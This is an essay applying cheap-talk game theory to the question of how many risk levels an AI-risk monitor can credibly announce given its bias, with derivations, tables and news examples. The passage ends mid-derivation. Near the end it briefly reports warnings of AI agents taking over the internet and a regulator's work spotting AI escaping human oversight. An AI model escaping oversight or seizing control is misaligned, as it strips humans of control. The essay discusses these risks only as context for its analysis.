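# Cheap talk and coarse AI risk announcements: when a suspected monitor can only be believed in broad categories

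## What makes a risk announcement believable

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked by the listener. Many official statements about risk come close to this. An agency can freely rate a danger "moderate", can change the rating next month, and often relies on evidence it cannot show. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much such statements can convey when speaker and listener want somewhat different things. Their main finding is that the listener can learn something, but only in broad categories, which get broader as the two sides' wishes diverge. This is relevant to any organization that tracks the progress of artificial intelligence and also has views about what governments should do.

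In an invented case, a public body measures how fast AI systems are speeding up AI research, and a government decides how hard to slow that research down. The evidence and the response are both measured on a scale from 0 to 100. A government that could see all the evidence would match its response to it, doing nothing at 0, choosing a response of 40 at 40, and ordering a complete halt at 100. The measuring body always wants a response 5 points stronger, so on evidence of 40 it would like 45. The government knows about this 5-point difference, but it sees only what the body announces, not the evidence.

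The measuring body is the *monitor*, and the government is its *audience*. In other cases the audience might be a company's board or the general public. The gap of 5 points, a twentieth of the scale, is the monitor's *bias*. A monitor can be biased in this sense while measuring accurately and acting in good faith. It may weigh the danger of a runaway speed-up more heavily than a ministry that is also responsible for jobs and growth, and it may be right to. Bias can also run downward, since a body that promotes the domestic AI industry might want 5 points less than the government does.

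### Why no exact figure survives

Suppose the government takes the monitor at its word. The evidence stands at 40 and the monitor wants 45, so it announces 45 and gets it. But the government knows what the monitor wants, so it starts subtracting 5 points from every announcement. The monitor then announces 50, the government subtracts 10, the monitor announces 55, and so on. No discount ends this, because the monitor can always add back whatever the government subtracts, plus 5. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe the same problem with a job applicant who wants an employer to think she is slightly more able than she is.

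*Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich 1995) gives a version in which a bank regulator has a target level of risk for banks, and the banks prefer slightly more. A bank that knew the exact target would add its own margin. So the regulator understates the target, the bank expects this and adds more, and the regulator has to understate further.

Checking or commitment could stop the spiral, but cheap talk by definition lacks both. If the government could inspect the measurements, it would catch a false 45. *Commitment* is the monitor's ability to fix its announcement rule before it sees the evidence and to have someone hold it to the rule. For example, a monitor has commitment if it publishes its conversion formula in January and lets an outside auditor run the formula on the June data. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute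 of Technology, uses these two features to distinguish cheap talk from related models of communication. The lack of commitment can also hurt the speaker, who, as Crawford (1998) points out in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, would sometimes do better by binding itself to the truth and so being believed.

### Why a broad category can survive

Suppose the monitor can use only two words, "moderate" for evidence below 40 and "severe" for evidence above 40, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely beforehand. If the monitor says "moderate", the government knows only that the evidence lies between 0 and 40, so it responds at the midpoint, 20. If the monitor says "severe", the government responds at 70, the midpoint between 40 and 100.

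A monitor has no reason to exaggerate if doing so would move the government's response further from the one it wants. Suppose the evidence stands at 30 and the monitor wants a response of 35. Truthfully announcing "moderate" produces a response of 20, which is 15 too low, while falsely announcing "severe" produces 70, which is 35 too high. The monitor therefore tells the truth out of self-interest because, in Farrell and Rabin's words, "the only available exaggerations are too large to be tempting". When the evidence is exactly 40, the monitor wants 45, and either announcement produces a response that is off by 25. Below 40 it does better with "moderate" and above 40 with "severe", so the government can believe both announcements.

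The two sides cannot choose the line freely. If they tried to put it at 50, the government would respond at 25 and 75, and a monitor with evidence of 47 that wanted a response of 52 would get closer to that by announcing "severe". The government would eventually notice that "severe" now covered milder cases and would respond less strongly to it. The monitor would then shift the line again, and these adjustments would continue until the line settled at 40.

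A pattern of announcing and responding is an *equilibrium* when neither side could do better by changing its own part while the other side keeps to its part. Announcing "moderate" or "severe", with a line at 40, is part of an equilibrium, but honestly announcing exact figures is not, because the monitor would immediately stop doing so. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, argues that people reach an equilibrium mostly by learning from similar cases and rarely by reasoning about a new situation. Few governments have a long record of AI risk announcements to learn from, so the equilibrium is a better guide to the habits that would form after some years than to how anyone will respond to the first alert.

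The monitor's 5-point bias does not raise the government's response on average. In the example, the government responds at 20 two times in five and at 70 three times in five, which averages 50, the same average it would have chosen if it had seen the evidence itself. But the bias leaves both sides worse off because it makes the response less precise. Evidence of 41 and evidence of 99 both draw a response of 70.

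Worse outcomes are always possible. If the government ignores the monitor, the monitor has no reason to choose its words with care, and if those words no longer depend on the evidence, the government is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this *babbling*. In the running case, the government would set its response at 50 every quarter without reading the bulletins. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, even when both parties want exactly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd when the parties agree like this. They argue that people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a word and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

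When the bias is large, the monitor's announcements can't be believed. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a job applicant wants the better-paid job whether or not she is fit for it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able. A monitor that wants a complete halt however weak the evidence would be equally uninformative. Even a bias of 25 points would be too much in the running case. Wherever the two sides drew the line between "moderate" and "severe", a monitor with evidence just below it would prefer to announce "severe", and the line would keep moving down until "severe" covered practically the whole scale. When the bias is smaller but not zero, a few broad categories can hold, and their number depends on the size of the bias.

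### Precise words and precise information

The monitor could announce a figure with a decimal point instead of a word like "severe", but in the two-word equilibrium the government would learn no more from it. Any figure above 40 would come to mean "severe" and any figure below it "moderate", so the government would respond at 70 whether it read 73.4 or 91.2.

Farrell and Rabin let their applicant say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, and the exchange works just as well if the employer knows the code. For Crawford, a cheap-talk message means, in practice, that the speaker prefers the response it expects to these words over any other response it could get. On that view, a message is as precise as the response it selects, so anyone judging a risk scale should count the different responses its announcements produce rather than the different announcements the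 monitor can print.

Decimals may still do harm. Conlon, in *Can the government talk cheap?*, objects that broad categories remain credible only if a small change of wording cannot shift the audience's beliefs by a small amount. The monitor with evidence of 30 wants the government to believe 35. Neither of its two words produces that belief, but "moderate, towards the upper end" might, if the government read it as slightly more alarming than plain "moderate". Once such phrases work, the monitor will use them whenever they help, the government will learn to discount them, and the same spiral that occurred with exact figures will return. Conlon finds it implausible that a public would respond in sudden jumps to wording that changes smoothly.

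Haubrich describes one way around the objection. If the audience treats any wording outside the expected categories as a sign that something has gone badly wrong, and responds in a way the announcer dislikes, the announcer will keep to those categories. He admits that whether a real audience would do so is a matter of psychology. A published scale with a fixed list of levels probably helps, because it tells the audience which statements count as announcements. Officials lose this benefit when they explain in interviews that the current level is "almost" the next one up.

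Conlon's objection is much weaker when the response itself comes in steps. A government that can only license or refuse a training run cannot make its response slightly stricter or looser. But Conlon adds that the objection still applies if the steps are only the modeller's simplification of a continuous range of options.

### Where the theory came from

Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980) that secrecy matters most when interests are flatly opposed and revelation matters most when they coincide. He called the cases in between "mixed-motive games" and complained that English has no good word for the relationship between the players, who are partners and adversaries at once. The background paper to the 2005 Nobel Prize, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann, credits him with stressing that almost all decisions involving several people are of this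 kind. One of his parlour games comes close to cheap talk. Two players divide up a map of the United States and may tell each other how much they value each state, but lies go unpunished and neither player can prove a claim. Schelling suspected that allowing the players to talk would not change the game much.

He did not work out how much talk could convey in the mixed cases, and according to Wolitzky, that gap prompted the field's founding paper, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The paper studied a better-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. It proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only which interval of the scale the truth lies in. It also proved that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences move closer, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey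 developed a similar model at about the same time and circulated it in 1981, but it was not published until 2007. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, supplied a correct proof, and confirmed the theorem.

A rival line of work also began in 1981, with papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, speakers in these papers hold information that others can verify, so they can stay silent but cannot lie. Which of the two theories fits an AI monitor depends on how much of the monitor's evidence outsiders can inspect.

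### A choice or a consequence

Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, applied the 1982 model to the United States Federal Reserve. He argued that because the Fed would like to steer what markets expect, it cannot state its aims both precisely and credibly, though it can credibly give ranges. On this reading, a wary public will not believe official language more precise than that.

Speakers can also be vague for reasons unrelated to suspicion of their motives. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of Treasury markets from 1994 through 2025. Markets reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise, and the researchers conclude that precision about the path of interest rates over several years can backfire. A central bank worried about this might stay vague even if markets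 would believe precise guidance. Gati and Handlan (2025), in *Reputation for Confidence*, attribute deliberate imprecision to a gap between how sure the bank is of its forecasts and how sure the public thinks it is. Internal Fed documents and newspaper texts mostly fit their model, except that the Fed responds less to its reputation than the model predicts.

The same doubt applies to any AI risk scale with only a few categories, or *levels*, because outsiders may be unable to tell why it has so few. With *chosen coarseness*, the audience would have believed twenty levels, but the designers wanted fewer, perhaps because a few are easier to remember or because each one triggers a prepared measure. With *forced coarseness*, the audience suspects the monitor of wanting a stronger or weaker response than the evidence warrants, and would not believe finer distinctions if the monitor drew them.

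The way to fix a coarse scale depends on whether the designer chose it or suspicion forced it. A designer who chose four levels can move to eight and expect the audience to learn more. If suspicion limited the scale to four, extra labels would add nothing, because the audience would keep lumping neighbouring levels together. The designer would have to work on the bias, outside checking or commitment instead. To judge which kind of scale they are dealing with, designers and critics first need to know how many levels a given bias allows.

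## How many levels a biased monitor can credibly use

In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, the size of the bias determines how many levels the monitor can credibly use. The best-known version makes two simplifying assumptions. First, the evidence, x, can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely beforehand. This is the running case's 100-point scale divided by 100. Second, each side's loss is the square of the distance between the audience's response, a, and the response that side wants. The audience wants x, so it loses (a − x)². The monitor wants x + b, where b is its bias, so it loses (a − x − b)². A miss of 0.2 is therefore four times as bad as a miss of 0.1, and the direction of the miss doesn't matter. In the running case, the government and the measuring body are 5 points apart, so b is 0.05, and the model assumes the government knows this.

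An audience with squared losses does best by responding with the average of the values it still considers possible. If it knows only that the evidence lies in some interval, that average is the midpoint.

### The rule for drawing the lines

Take two neighbouring levels that meet at a line t, the lower one w wide and the upper one v wide. The audience responds to the lower level at t − w/2 and to the upper level at t + v/2. A monitor whose evidence is exactly t wants t + b, and it must find these two responses equally good. If it preferred the upper one, so would a monitor with evidence just below the line, which would then exaggerate. If it preferred the lower one, a monitor just above the line would understate. The two responses must therefore be equally far from t + b:

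(t + b) − (t − w/2) = (t + v/2) − (t + b)

This simplifies to v = w + 4b, so each level is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, wherever the line between them falls on the scale.

The levels also have to fill the scale. If the bottom level has width w₁ and there are N levels, their widths are w₁, w₁ + 4b, w₁ + 8b and so on, and they add up to N·w₁ + 2bN(N − 1). Setting this sum equal to 1 gives

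w₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

The bottom level must have some width, so N levels are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as a benchmark for language models and solves this condition for the largest possible N, which is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. For a small bias this is close to 1/√(2b), so doubling the number of levels requires cutting the bias to about a quarter.

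The derivation assumed that each announcement covers an unbroken stretch of the scale, a pattern that economists call a *partition equilibrium*. Wolitzky gives a short proof of Crawford and Sobel's result that every equilibrium has this form. For any two different responses that the monitor brings about in equilibrium, there is a value of the evidence at which the monitor is indifferent between them. It prefers the lower response below that value and the higher one above it, so the evidence behind each response forms an interval. At the point of indifference, the response that the monitor wants and the one that the audience would want both lie between the two. These preferred responses are b apart, so the original two are at least b apart, and only about 1/b responses fit on the scale. For a bias of 0.04, this argument gives a limit of about 25 levels, far more than the exact calculation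 allows.

### A bias of four points in a hundred

With b = 0.04, each level is 0.16 wider than the one below it. Across four levels, these increments take up 2 × 0.04 × 4 × 3 = 0.96 of the scale. The remaining 0.04 is split equally among the four levels, so their widths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries are at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the audience responds at 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. A fifth level is impossible because the increments would need 1.6 times the length of the scale.

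The line at 0.51 holds for the same reason as the line at 40 in the two-word example. A monitor with evidence of 0.51 wants a response of 0.55. The third level gives it 0.345 and the fourth gives it 0.755, each 0.205 away from the response it wants.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues work out the same partition for four sizes of bias:

| Bias (b) | Levels | Widths in points out of 100, from the bottom up | Lines between levels, in points |
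|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.3, 6.3, 10.3, 14.3, 18.3, 22.3, 26.3 | 2.3, 8.6, 18.9, 33.1, 51.4, 73.7 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 1, 17, 33, 49 | 1, 18, 51 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 1.3, 33.3, 65.3 | 1.3, 34.7 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 26, 74 | 26 |

Even a monitor whose bias is one point on the 100-point scale can credibly use at most seven levels, and the top one covers more than a quarter of the scale. The running case, with a bias of 0.05, allows three levels rather than the two used so far. The boundaries between them are at about 13 and 47.

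### The largest bias a scale tolerates

Someone designing a scale usually starts with a number of levels and needs to know how much bias would still let those levels be credible. Solving the inequality for the bias shows that a monitor can credibly use N levels only if its bias is below 1/(2N(N − 1)).

| Levels | Bias must be below | In points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 25 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 8.3 |
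| 4 | 1/24 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1/40 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1/60 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1/180 | 0.6 |

A monitor can credibly use two levels even if it seriously disagrees with the government, but five levels require close agreement. On a scale where 0 means leaving AI research alone and 100 means halting it, a monitor with five believable levels must want a response within 2.5 points of the one the government wants, and two officials in the same ministry could easily differ by more than that.

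The limits are also generous, because the bottom level shrinks to nothing as the bias approaches them. A four-level scale with b = 0.04 meets the condition, but its bottom level covers only one-hundredth of the scale and would hardly ever be in force. For the bottom level to cover at least a tenth of the scale, the bias must not exceed 0.025 with four levels, or 0.0125 with five, which is half the five-level limit in the table.

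The number of credible levels depends on the bias as a share of the range still in doubt. If published benchmark results have already convinced everyone that the evidence lies between 0.6 and 1, the remaining range is 0.4 long. A bias of 0.04 is now a tenth of that range, and the monitor can credibly divide it into at most two levels. A monitor whose bias allows four levels when nothing is known may therefore be able to add only one distinction once the public roughly knows where the evidence lies.

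### Exact about one end, vague about the other

The levels in the first table always widen towards the top, so a monitor that wants more alarm than its audience can report low risk more precisely than high risk. With b = 0.04, the monitor can distinguish evidence of 0.005 from evidence of 0.02, but it has only one level for everything between 0.51 and 1.

An announcement of very low risk goes against the monitor's leaning, so the audience has little reason to doubt it. At higher levels, the monitor avoids claiming the next level up only because the response would overshoot what it wants. The wider a level is, the further the response to an honest announcement can fall short of what the monitor wants, and the more the response to the next level must overshoot. At the boundary of 0.18, the honest response is 0.125 too low for the monitor, so the response to the next level must be 0.125 too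 high. That requires a wide level, but a monitor near the upper end of that level then gets a response 0.205 too low, so the level above must be wider still.

A reassuring monitor, which wants less alarm than its audience, has the same problem in reverse. Dean (2017) derives this case in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, and finds that each level is narrower than the one below it by four times the gap. With a gap of 0.04, the widths from the bottom up are 0.49, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.01. An agency whose job is to promote the domestic AI industry could credibly single out the very worst cases, because it would never raise such an alarm without cause, but its "low risk" category would cover almost half the scale.

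Lu's preliminary draft *Monotonic Cheap Talk* (2018) finds a similar pattern among several advisers. Those who lean most towards large actions are informative when the audience's desired action is smallest, and those who lean towards small actions are informative when it is largest.

The asymmetry is a problem for a monitor that leans towards alarm, because its categories are broadest when the evidence of risk is strongest. That is when the government most needs detail, since it faces the hard choice of whether to slow AI research considerably, slow it drastically or halt it. In the worked example, the government responds at 0.755 whether the evidence is 0.55 or 0.95.

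### What the vagueness costs, and who pays

The *residual error* is the average squared gap between the truth and the audience's best estimate after the announcement. Within a level of width w, the squared gap averages w²/12. The evidence falls in that level with probability w, so the level contributes w³/12, and the residual error is the sum of these contributions. Because the widths rise in equal steps around an average of 1/N, the sum has a simple form:

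residual error = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first part is the error that N equal levels would leave, and the second is the error added because the levels are unequal. For b = 0.04 and four levels, the parts are 0.0052 and 0.0080, for a total of 0.0132, so the unequal widths add more error than the small number of levels does. An unbiased monitor with three equal levels would leave an error of only 0.0093, so an audience would learn more from it than from this one with four.

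The monitor's own loss is the residual error plus b². It bears the same imprecision as the audience, and on top of that the response falls short of its wishes by b on average. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tabulate both losses, and taking the square root of the residual error converts it into a typical miss in points out of 100:

| Bias (b) | Residual error | Typical miss, in points | Monitor's loss | Monitor's loss if the audience saw everything |
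|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 5.7 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 11.5 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 16.2 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 18.8 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

A few uneven levels are much better than announcements that carry no information, which would leave a residual error of 0.0833 and a typical miss of almost 29 points. But the monitor with b = 0.04 still loses about nine times as much as it would if the audience could read its evidence directly. Before the evidence comes in, it would therefore commit to not exaggerating if it could.

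The number of levels is a poor measure of what the audience learns. With b = 0.04, the monitor could use three levels instead of four, with lines at 0.173 and 0.507, and the residual error would be 0.0135 instead of 0.0132. The fourth level reduces the error by only about 2 per cent because it covers a narrow range at the bottom of the scale, where the evidence seldom falls. The second level reduces the error much more, from 0.0833 to 0.0224. When a slight rise in bias removes the fourth level, the error rises smoothly, because the level's width has already shrunk to zero by the time it disappears. The scale does not suddenly lose a quarter of its value.

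In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) object for a related reason to calling the equilibrium with the most levels the "most informative" one, as is usually done. Adding a level usually moves the existing dividing lines, so the finer scale can lose distinctions that the coarser one made. Under the three-level scale above, the audience can tell evidence of 0.16 from evidence of 0.175, but under the four-level scale it cannot, because both fall in the level between 0.01 and 0.18. On average, the audience still learns more from four levels than from three.

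### Why expect as many levels as the bias allows

The formula gives the maximum number of levels. A monitor with b = 0.04 can have four levels in equilibrium, but it can also have three, two or one, and one level is babbling. The theory therefore allows a scale to work with fewer levels than the maximum, but it rules out an audience responding in more distinct ways than the maximum, at least once both sides have learned what to expect from each other and as long as the model's assumptions hold.

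Both sides do better on average with the finest scale, but Chen and colleagues don't find this a compelling reason to expect it, because a monitor that already knows its evidence may prefer a coarser one. For example, a monitor with b = 0.04 and evidence of 0.46 wants a response of 0.50. Babbling gives it exactly that, while the four-level scale gives it 0.345.

They propose a different test, called *no incentive to separate*. A scale passes if a monitor with the lowest possible evidence would not want to prove that its evidence is that low. Suppose this monitor has evidence of 0 and wants a response of 0.04. Proof would get it a response of 0, which misses by 0.040. Under babbling it gets 0.50, and under the three-level scale it gets 0.087, which misses by 0.047, so in both cases it would prefer to prove its evidence. Under the four-level scale it gets 0.005, which misses by only 0.035,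 so it would not. Only the scale with the most levels passes. In the uniform case, a scale fails whenever its bottom level is wider than 4b, which is also exactly when there is room for another level below it.

The test is reasonable if a monitor that leans towards alarm would find some way to be believed when it reports that there is nothing to worry about. Chen and colleagues describe several situations in which it would. In one, the monitor can prove an upper limit on the strength of its evidence, but not a lower limit. Their example is a committee that wants the public to think it deliberated for longer than it did. The time of its announcement sets a maximum on how long it deliberated, but the members may have been idle for part of that time. Similarly, an AI monitor might be able to show outsiders the tasks that a system had failed but not those it had passed. This kind of proof rules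 out every scale that fails the test and makes no new ones possible. Being able to prove a lower limit would have a far larger effect, because a monitor with the strongest evidence would reveal it, then one with the next strongest, and so on until nothing remained hidden.

Chen and colleagues also show that the test holds if there is a small chance that the monitor is honest and the audience believes whatever it hears, or if the monitor faces a small penalty for lying. Both results require that stronger evidence never leads the monitor to make a lower announcement. The result with a penalty for lying also requires that a higher announcement never leads the audience to respond less.

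Later work on how people adjust to one another supports the same conclusion. In *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011), each side makes its best response to what the other did in the previous round. If the monitor wants a stronger response at every point of the scale, only the equilibrium with the most levels can recover from a small disturbance, and under mild conditions it does. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) assumes that both sides treat the available words as ordered from low to high. This kind of adjustment then leads to the equilibrium with the most levels from any starting point, provided a technical condition holds, as it does in the uniform case.

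On a scale of four equal quarters with a bias of 0.04, the lines between levels start at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and the audience responds to each level at its midpoint. The monitor then gains by using each higher level slightly early, which moves the lines to 0.21, 0.46 and 0.71. The audience notices and lowers its responses. The monitor's next adjustment moves the lines to 0.18, 0.42 and 0.68, and the drift continues towards 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, so the same labels come to mean different ranges of risk.

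Gordon and colleagues also find that a monitor biased towards alarm ends up using only the highest levels available to it. If it had ten numbered levels and a bias of 0.04, it would eventually announce only levels 7 to 10. Level 7 would mean practically no danger, and level 10 would cover everything above 0.51.

These arguments apply fairly well to published AI risk scales, whose levels have a fixed order that everyone knows. But they apply only after the two sides have had many chances to adjust.

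### When the assumptions change

The exact figures depend on squared losses and on evidence that is equally likely to fall anywhere, but the general result holds more widely. Wolitzky's proof works for any continuous distribution of the evidence and a broad class of preferences, provided that the monitor's wish always exceeds the audience's by at least some fixed amount. The monitor still reveals only intervals, and their number is still limited. The increments of 4b and the thresholds of 1/12 and 1/24 are specific to the uniform case. That case also guarantees that there is only one way to draw the lines for each number of levels, and Crawford and Sobel gave a more general condition that guarantees this too. As Gordon explains it, the condition requires that moving the first line up pushes all the later lines up. If it fails, there can be several scales with the same number of levels, and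 it is no longer certain that more levels are better for both sides.

In AI risk, severe danger may well be less likely than mild danger. If the probability density of the evidence falls in a straight line from its highest value at 0 to zero at 1, the average is 1/3 instead of 1/2. A monitor that leans towards alarm can then use two levels only if its bias is below 1/6, compared with 1/4 in the uniform case. At this limit, the lower level has shrunk until it covers only evidence of 0, and the other level leads to a response of 1/3. A monitor with evidence of 0 will admit it only if the response it wants, b, is closer to 0 than to 1/3. For a reassuring monitor, the same reasoning from the top of the scale raises the limit to 1/3. When disaster is rare, an alarmist monitor is therefore harder to believe than a complacent one with a bias of the same size, even if both measure equally well.

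Evidence that comes in large steps makes precise announcements easier to believe. In an example of Wolitzky's, the evidence can take only the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the bias is 3/16, a monitor with evidence of 0 gets closer to what it wants by claiming 1/4, so it won't always be honest. But if the values are equally likely and the bias is below 1/8, claiming the next value up would take the monitor further from what it wants than telling the truth, so it can report all four values exactly. On a continuous scale, reporting four levels requires a bias below 1/24. Some AI evidence comes in steps, such as whether a system has completed a particular cyberattack without help. The advantage disappears as the steps get smaller, because the monitor can then exaggerate by a little.

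The largest departures from the formula occur when the bias changes direction along the scale. Consider a monitor that agrees with the government at 0.5 but always wants to go one-eighth further from 0.5 than the evidence does. At 0.9 it wants 0.95, and at 0.1 it wants 0.05. It thinks the government overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence. The bias at the ends of the scale is 0.0625, which would allow only three levels if it applied everywhere in the same direction, but here the number of levels has no limit. The lines between levels can fall at distances of 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on from the point of agreement, halving each time, on both sides. The levels become finer towards the middle, where the monitor has almost no reason to mislead, and stay broad at the ends.

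Gordon calls this pattern an outward bias and reports that it always allows any number of levels. No equilibrium with a finite number of levels is stable in his sense, so there is no reason to expect repeated adjustment to stop at a particular number. Under the opposite pattern, an inward bias, the monitor wants a stronger response than the government does to weak evidence and a weaker one to strong evidence. Agreement at some point on the scale does not guarantee fine levels in this case. If the monitor's preferred response is shifted from the government's towards 0.5 by a fixed share of the distance, the number of levels is limited, and the widest are around the middle. When the number of levels is limited, Gordon finds that adjustment leads to the maximum or one fewer, and always to one fewer when the situation is symmetrical around the middle of the scale.

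According to Wolitzky, the mistake that Kono and Kandori corrected was in a different part of the theorem's proof. That part is meant to show that if N levels are possible, N − 1 levels are too, so every number from one up to the maximum is possible. In the uniform case this follows directly from the inequality, because if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1, it stays below 1 when N gets smaller. The thresholds and partitions in the tables therefore do not depend on the faulty step.

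## What changes when the audience only suspects a bias

The limits on credible levels all depend on b, the monitor's bias, and assume that the audience knows it. Nobody publishes b for a real monitor. A designer can estimate it roughly, and the audience usually knows even less. It may be unsure whether the monitor leans towards alarm, towards reassurance, or neither. This doubt limits what a monitor can credibly say even when it has no bias.

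### Putting a rough number on bias

We can estimate a bias by asking the monitor and the government how they would respond to the same evidence. For example, the response might be a pause before the next large training run, with the government choosing no pause on the weakest evidence and 50 weeks on the strongest. If the government would choose 20 weeks after seeing a particular set of test results and the monitor would choose 24, the gap is 4 weeks out of 50, so b is 0.08.

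The numbers below are invented only to illustrate the method. The government would choose 20 weeks in each case. A minus sign marks a lean towards reassurance.

| Monitor | Pause it would choose | Bias (b) | Most levels it can credibly use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 12 weeks | −0.16 | 2 |
| Safety non-profit | 24 weeks | +0.08 | 3 |
| Government agency | 21 weeks | +0.02 | 5 |

A designer should try at least a weak, a middling and a strong file, and check whether the gap changes size or direction, because the limits assume the same gap all along the scale. The number of levels also depends on the range. If the government would never go beyond 25 weeks, a gap of 4 weeks is 0.16 of the range, and the non-profit drops from three levels to two.

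An audience can more easily identify the incentives that bias each kind of monitor than measure the exact size of the bias. A developer earns money from releasing models, which gives it a reason to be reassuring. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, published in March 2026, puts the industry's spending at hundreds of billions of dollars and notes that much of the global economy now has a stake in that bet. But a developer may also gain from alarm if it leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

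A safety non-profit has a mission, and often donors, that make it take danger seriously. One example, described in the Irish Times, is METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Its head, Beth Barnes, said on a podcast in 2025 that "you should freak out". But METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and a monitor that needs developers' cooperation has a reason to avoid offending them. It gained a regulator as a client in late 2025, when the European Commission hired it to help officials spot signs of AI systems escaping human oversight.

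Barnes also said she would expect the world in general to agree that faster progress isn't worth even a 1 per cent risk of a takeover. If she is right, METR's bias is close to zero, because the public would make the same choice as her if it had the same evidence. The file test could check this. If a government read METR's evidence and still wanted a much shorter pause, that would show that the two sides disagree about more than the facts.

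A government agency answers to the same ministers as the department it advises, so its gap may be small, but it can be in either direction. Officials have a reason to overstate the danger if the public would blame them for a missed disaster, and a reason to play it down if their government wants to win a technological race. In the United States, for example, President Trump has stressed the importance of beating China, as the Washington State broadcaster TVW reported in 2026.

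A monitor can be sincere and still biased. Malmendier and Shanthikumar divide the explanations for over-favourable stock recommendations into strategic ones, in which analysts want to please company managers or win business for their bank, and non-strategic ones, in which analysts are too optimistic. Similarly, a monitor that sincerely reads the evidence as more alarming than the government does will want a longer pause, and if it expects the government to discount its words, it has a reason to strengthen them. Only if the monitor reports its reading without allowing for the discount can the government correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount, without losing any detail.

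The file test also has a weakness, because a monitor's answer about the pause it would choose is itself cheap talk. Past decisions are better evidence than a questionnaire, especially decisions that left the monitor worse off in some way.

### Accusations from both directions

AI warnings already face this kind of suspicion. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would suit it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that damaging them would make no sense for it. TVW reports the more general charge that talk of doomsday distracts from more immediate harms and could produce rules that favour technology giants over smaller competitors. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist,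 who has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and considers centralized control of AI the biggest danger.

The opposite charge is that developers take the danger too lightly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10 per cent, resigned, according to an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News carried in September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". In the same week Anthropic said it had strengthened the safeguards in its latest models, and within days Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. The next day Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary.

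So within a year one company faced accusations of both exaggerating the danger and taking reckless risks with it. It replied mostly with statements about its own motives and conduct, which a sceptic has no more reason to believe than the original warnings.

Some speakers have ties that could bias them in different directions. Paul Christiano, who warned in a series of lectures in 2026 of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He also leads a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, which he still advises. Christiano and Wiblin state these ties at the start of the published lectures, and add that he speaks only for himself. A listener who knows all this still can't tell whether to adjust Christiano's estimate up or down. The listener also can't check the estimate because, as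 Christiano says, there is no quantitative model behind it and any number expresses someone's subjective opinion.

### Why a small doubt is enough to rule out exact figures

The standard analysis of such doubts comes from the stock market, where an investor can't be sure whether a brokerage's analyst rates shares to inform clients or to push the price up. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, showed that any such uncertainty prevents the analyst from revealing everything. They also found that rating categories like those that brokerages use arise as equilibria, without a regulator or designer having to impose them.

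The same reasoning applies to an AI monitor that is equally likely to be unbiased or to have a bias of 0.2. Suppose that an unbiased monitor announces its evidence exactly, and a biased, alarmist one adds 0.2. An announcement of 0.7 could then come from an unbiased monitor with evidence of 0.7 or an alarmist with evidence of 0.5, so the audience responds at the average, 0.6. But the unbiased monitor wanted 0.7, so it too has to exaggerate to be understood correctly, and this starts the spiral of exaggeration and discounting. If the chance of an alarmist were only 1 in 100, the first discount would be 0.002 instead of 0.1, but the spiral would still start.

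Two words can still be credible. Call the audience's response to "low" L and its response to "high" H, and let m be the midpoint between them. An unbiased monitor switches to "high" when its evidence reaches m. An alarmist switches at m − 0.2, because it then wants a response of exactly m. When the audience hears "low", it knows that the evidence is below m if the monitor is unbiased, and below m − 0.2 if it is an alarmist. With evidence equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the average over both possibilities is

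L = (m² + (m − 0.2)²) / (2(2m − 0.2))

The corresponding average for "high" is

H = (2 − m² − (m − 0.2)²) / (2(2.2 − 2m))

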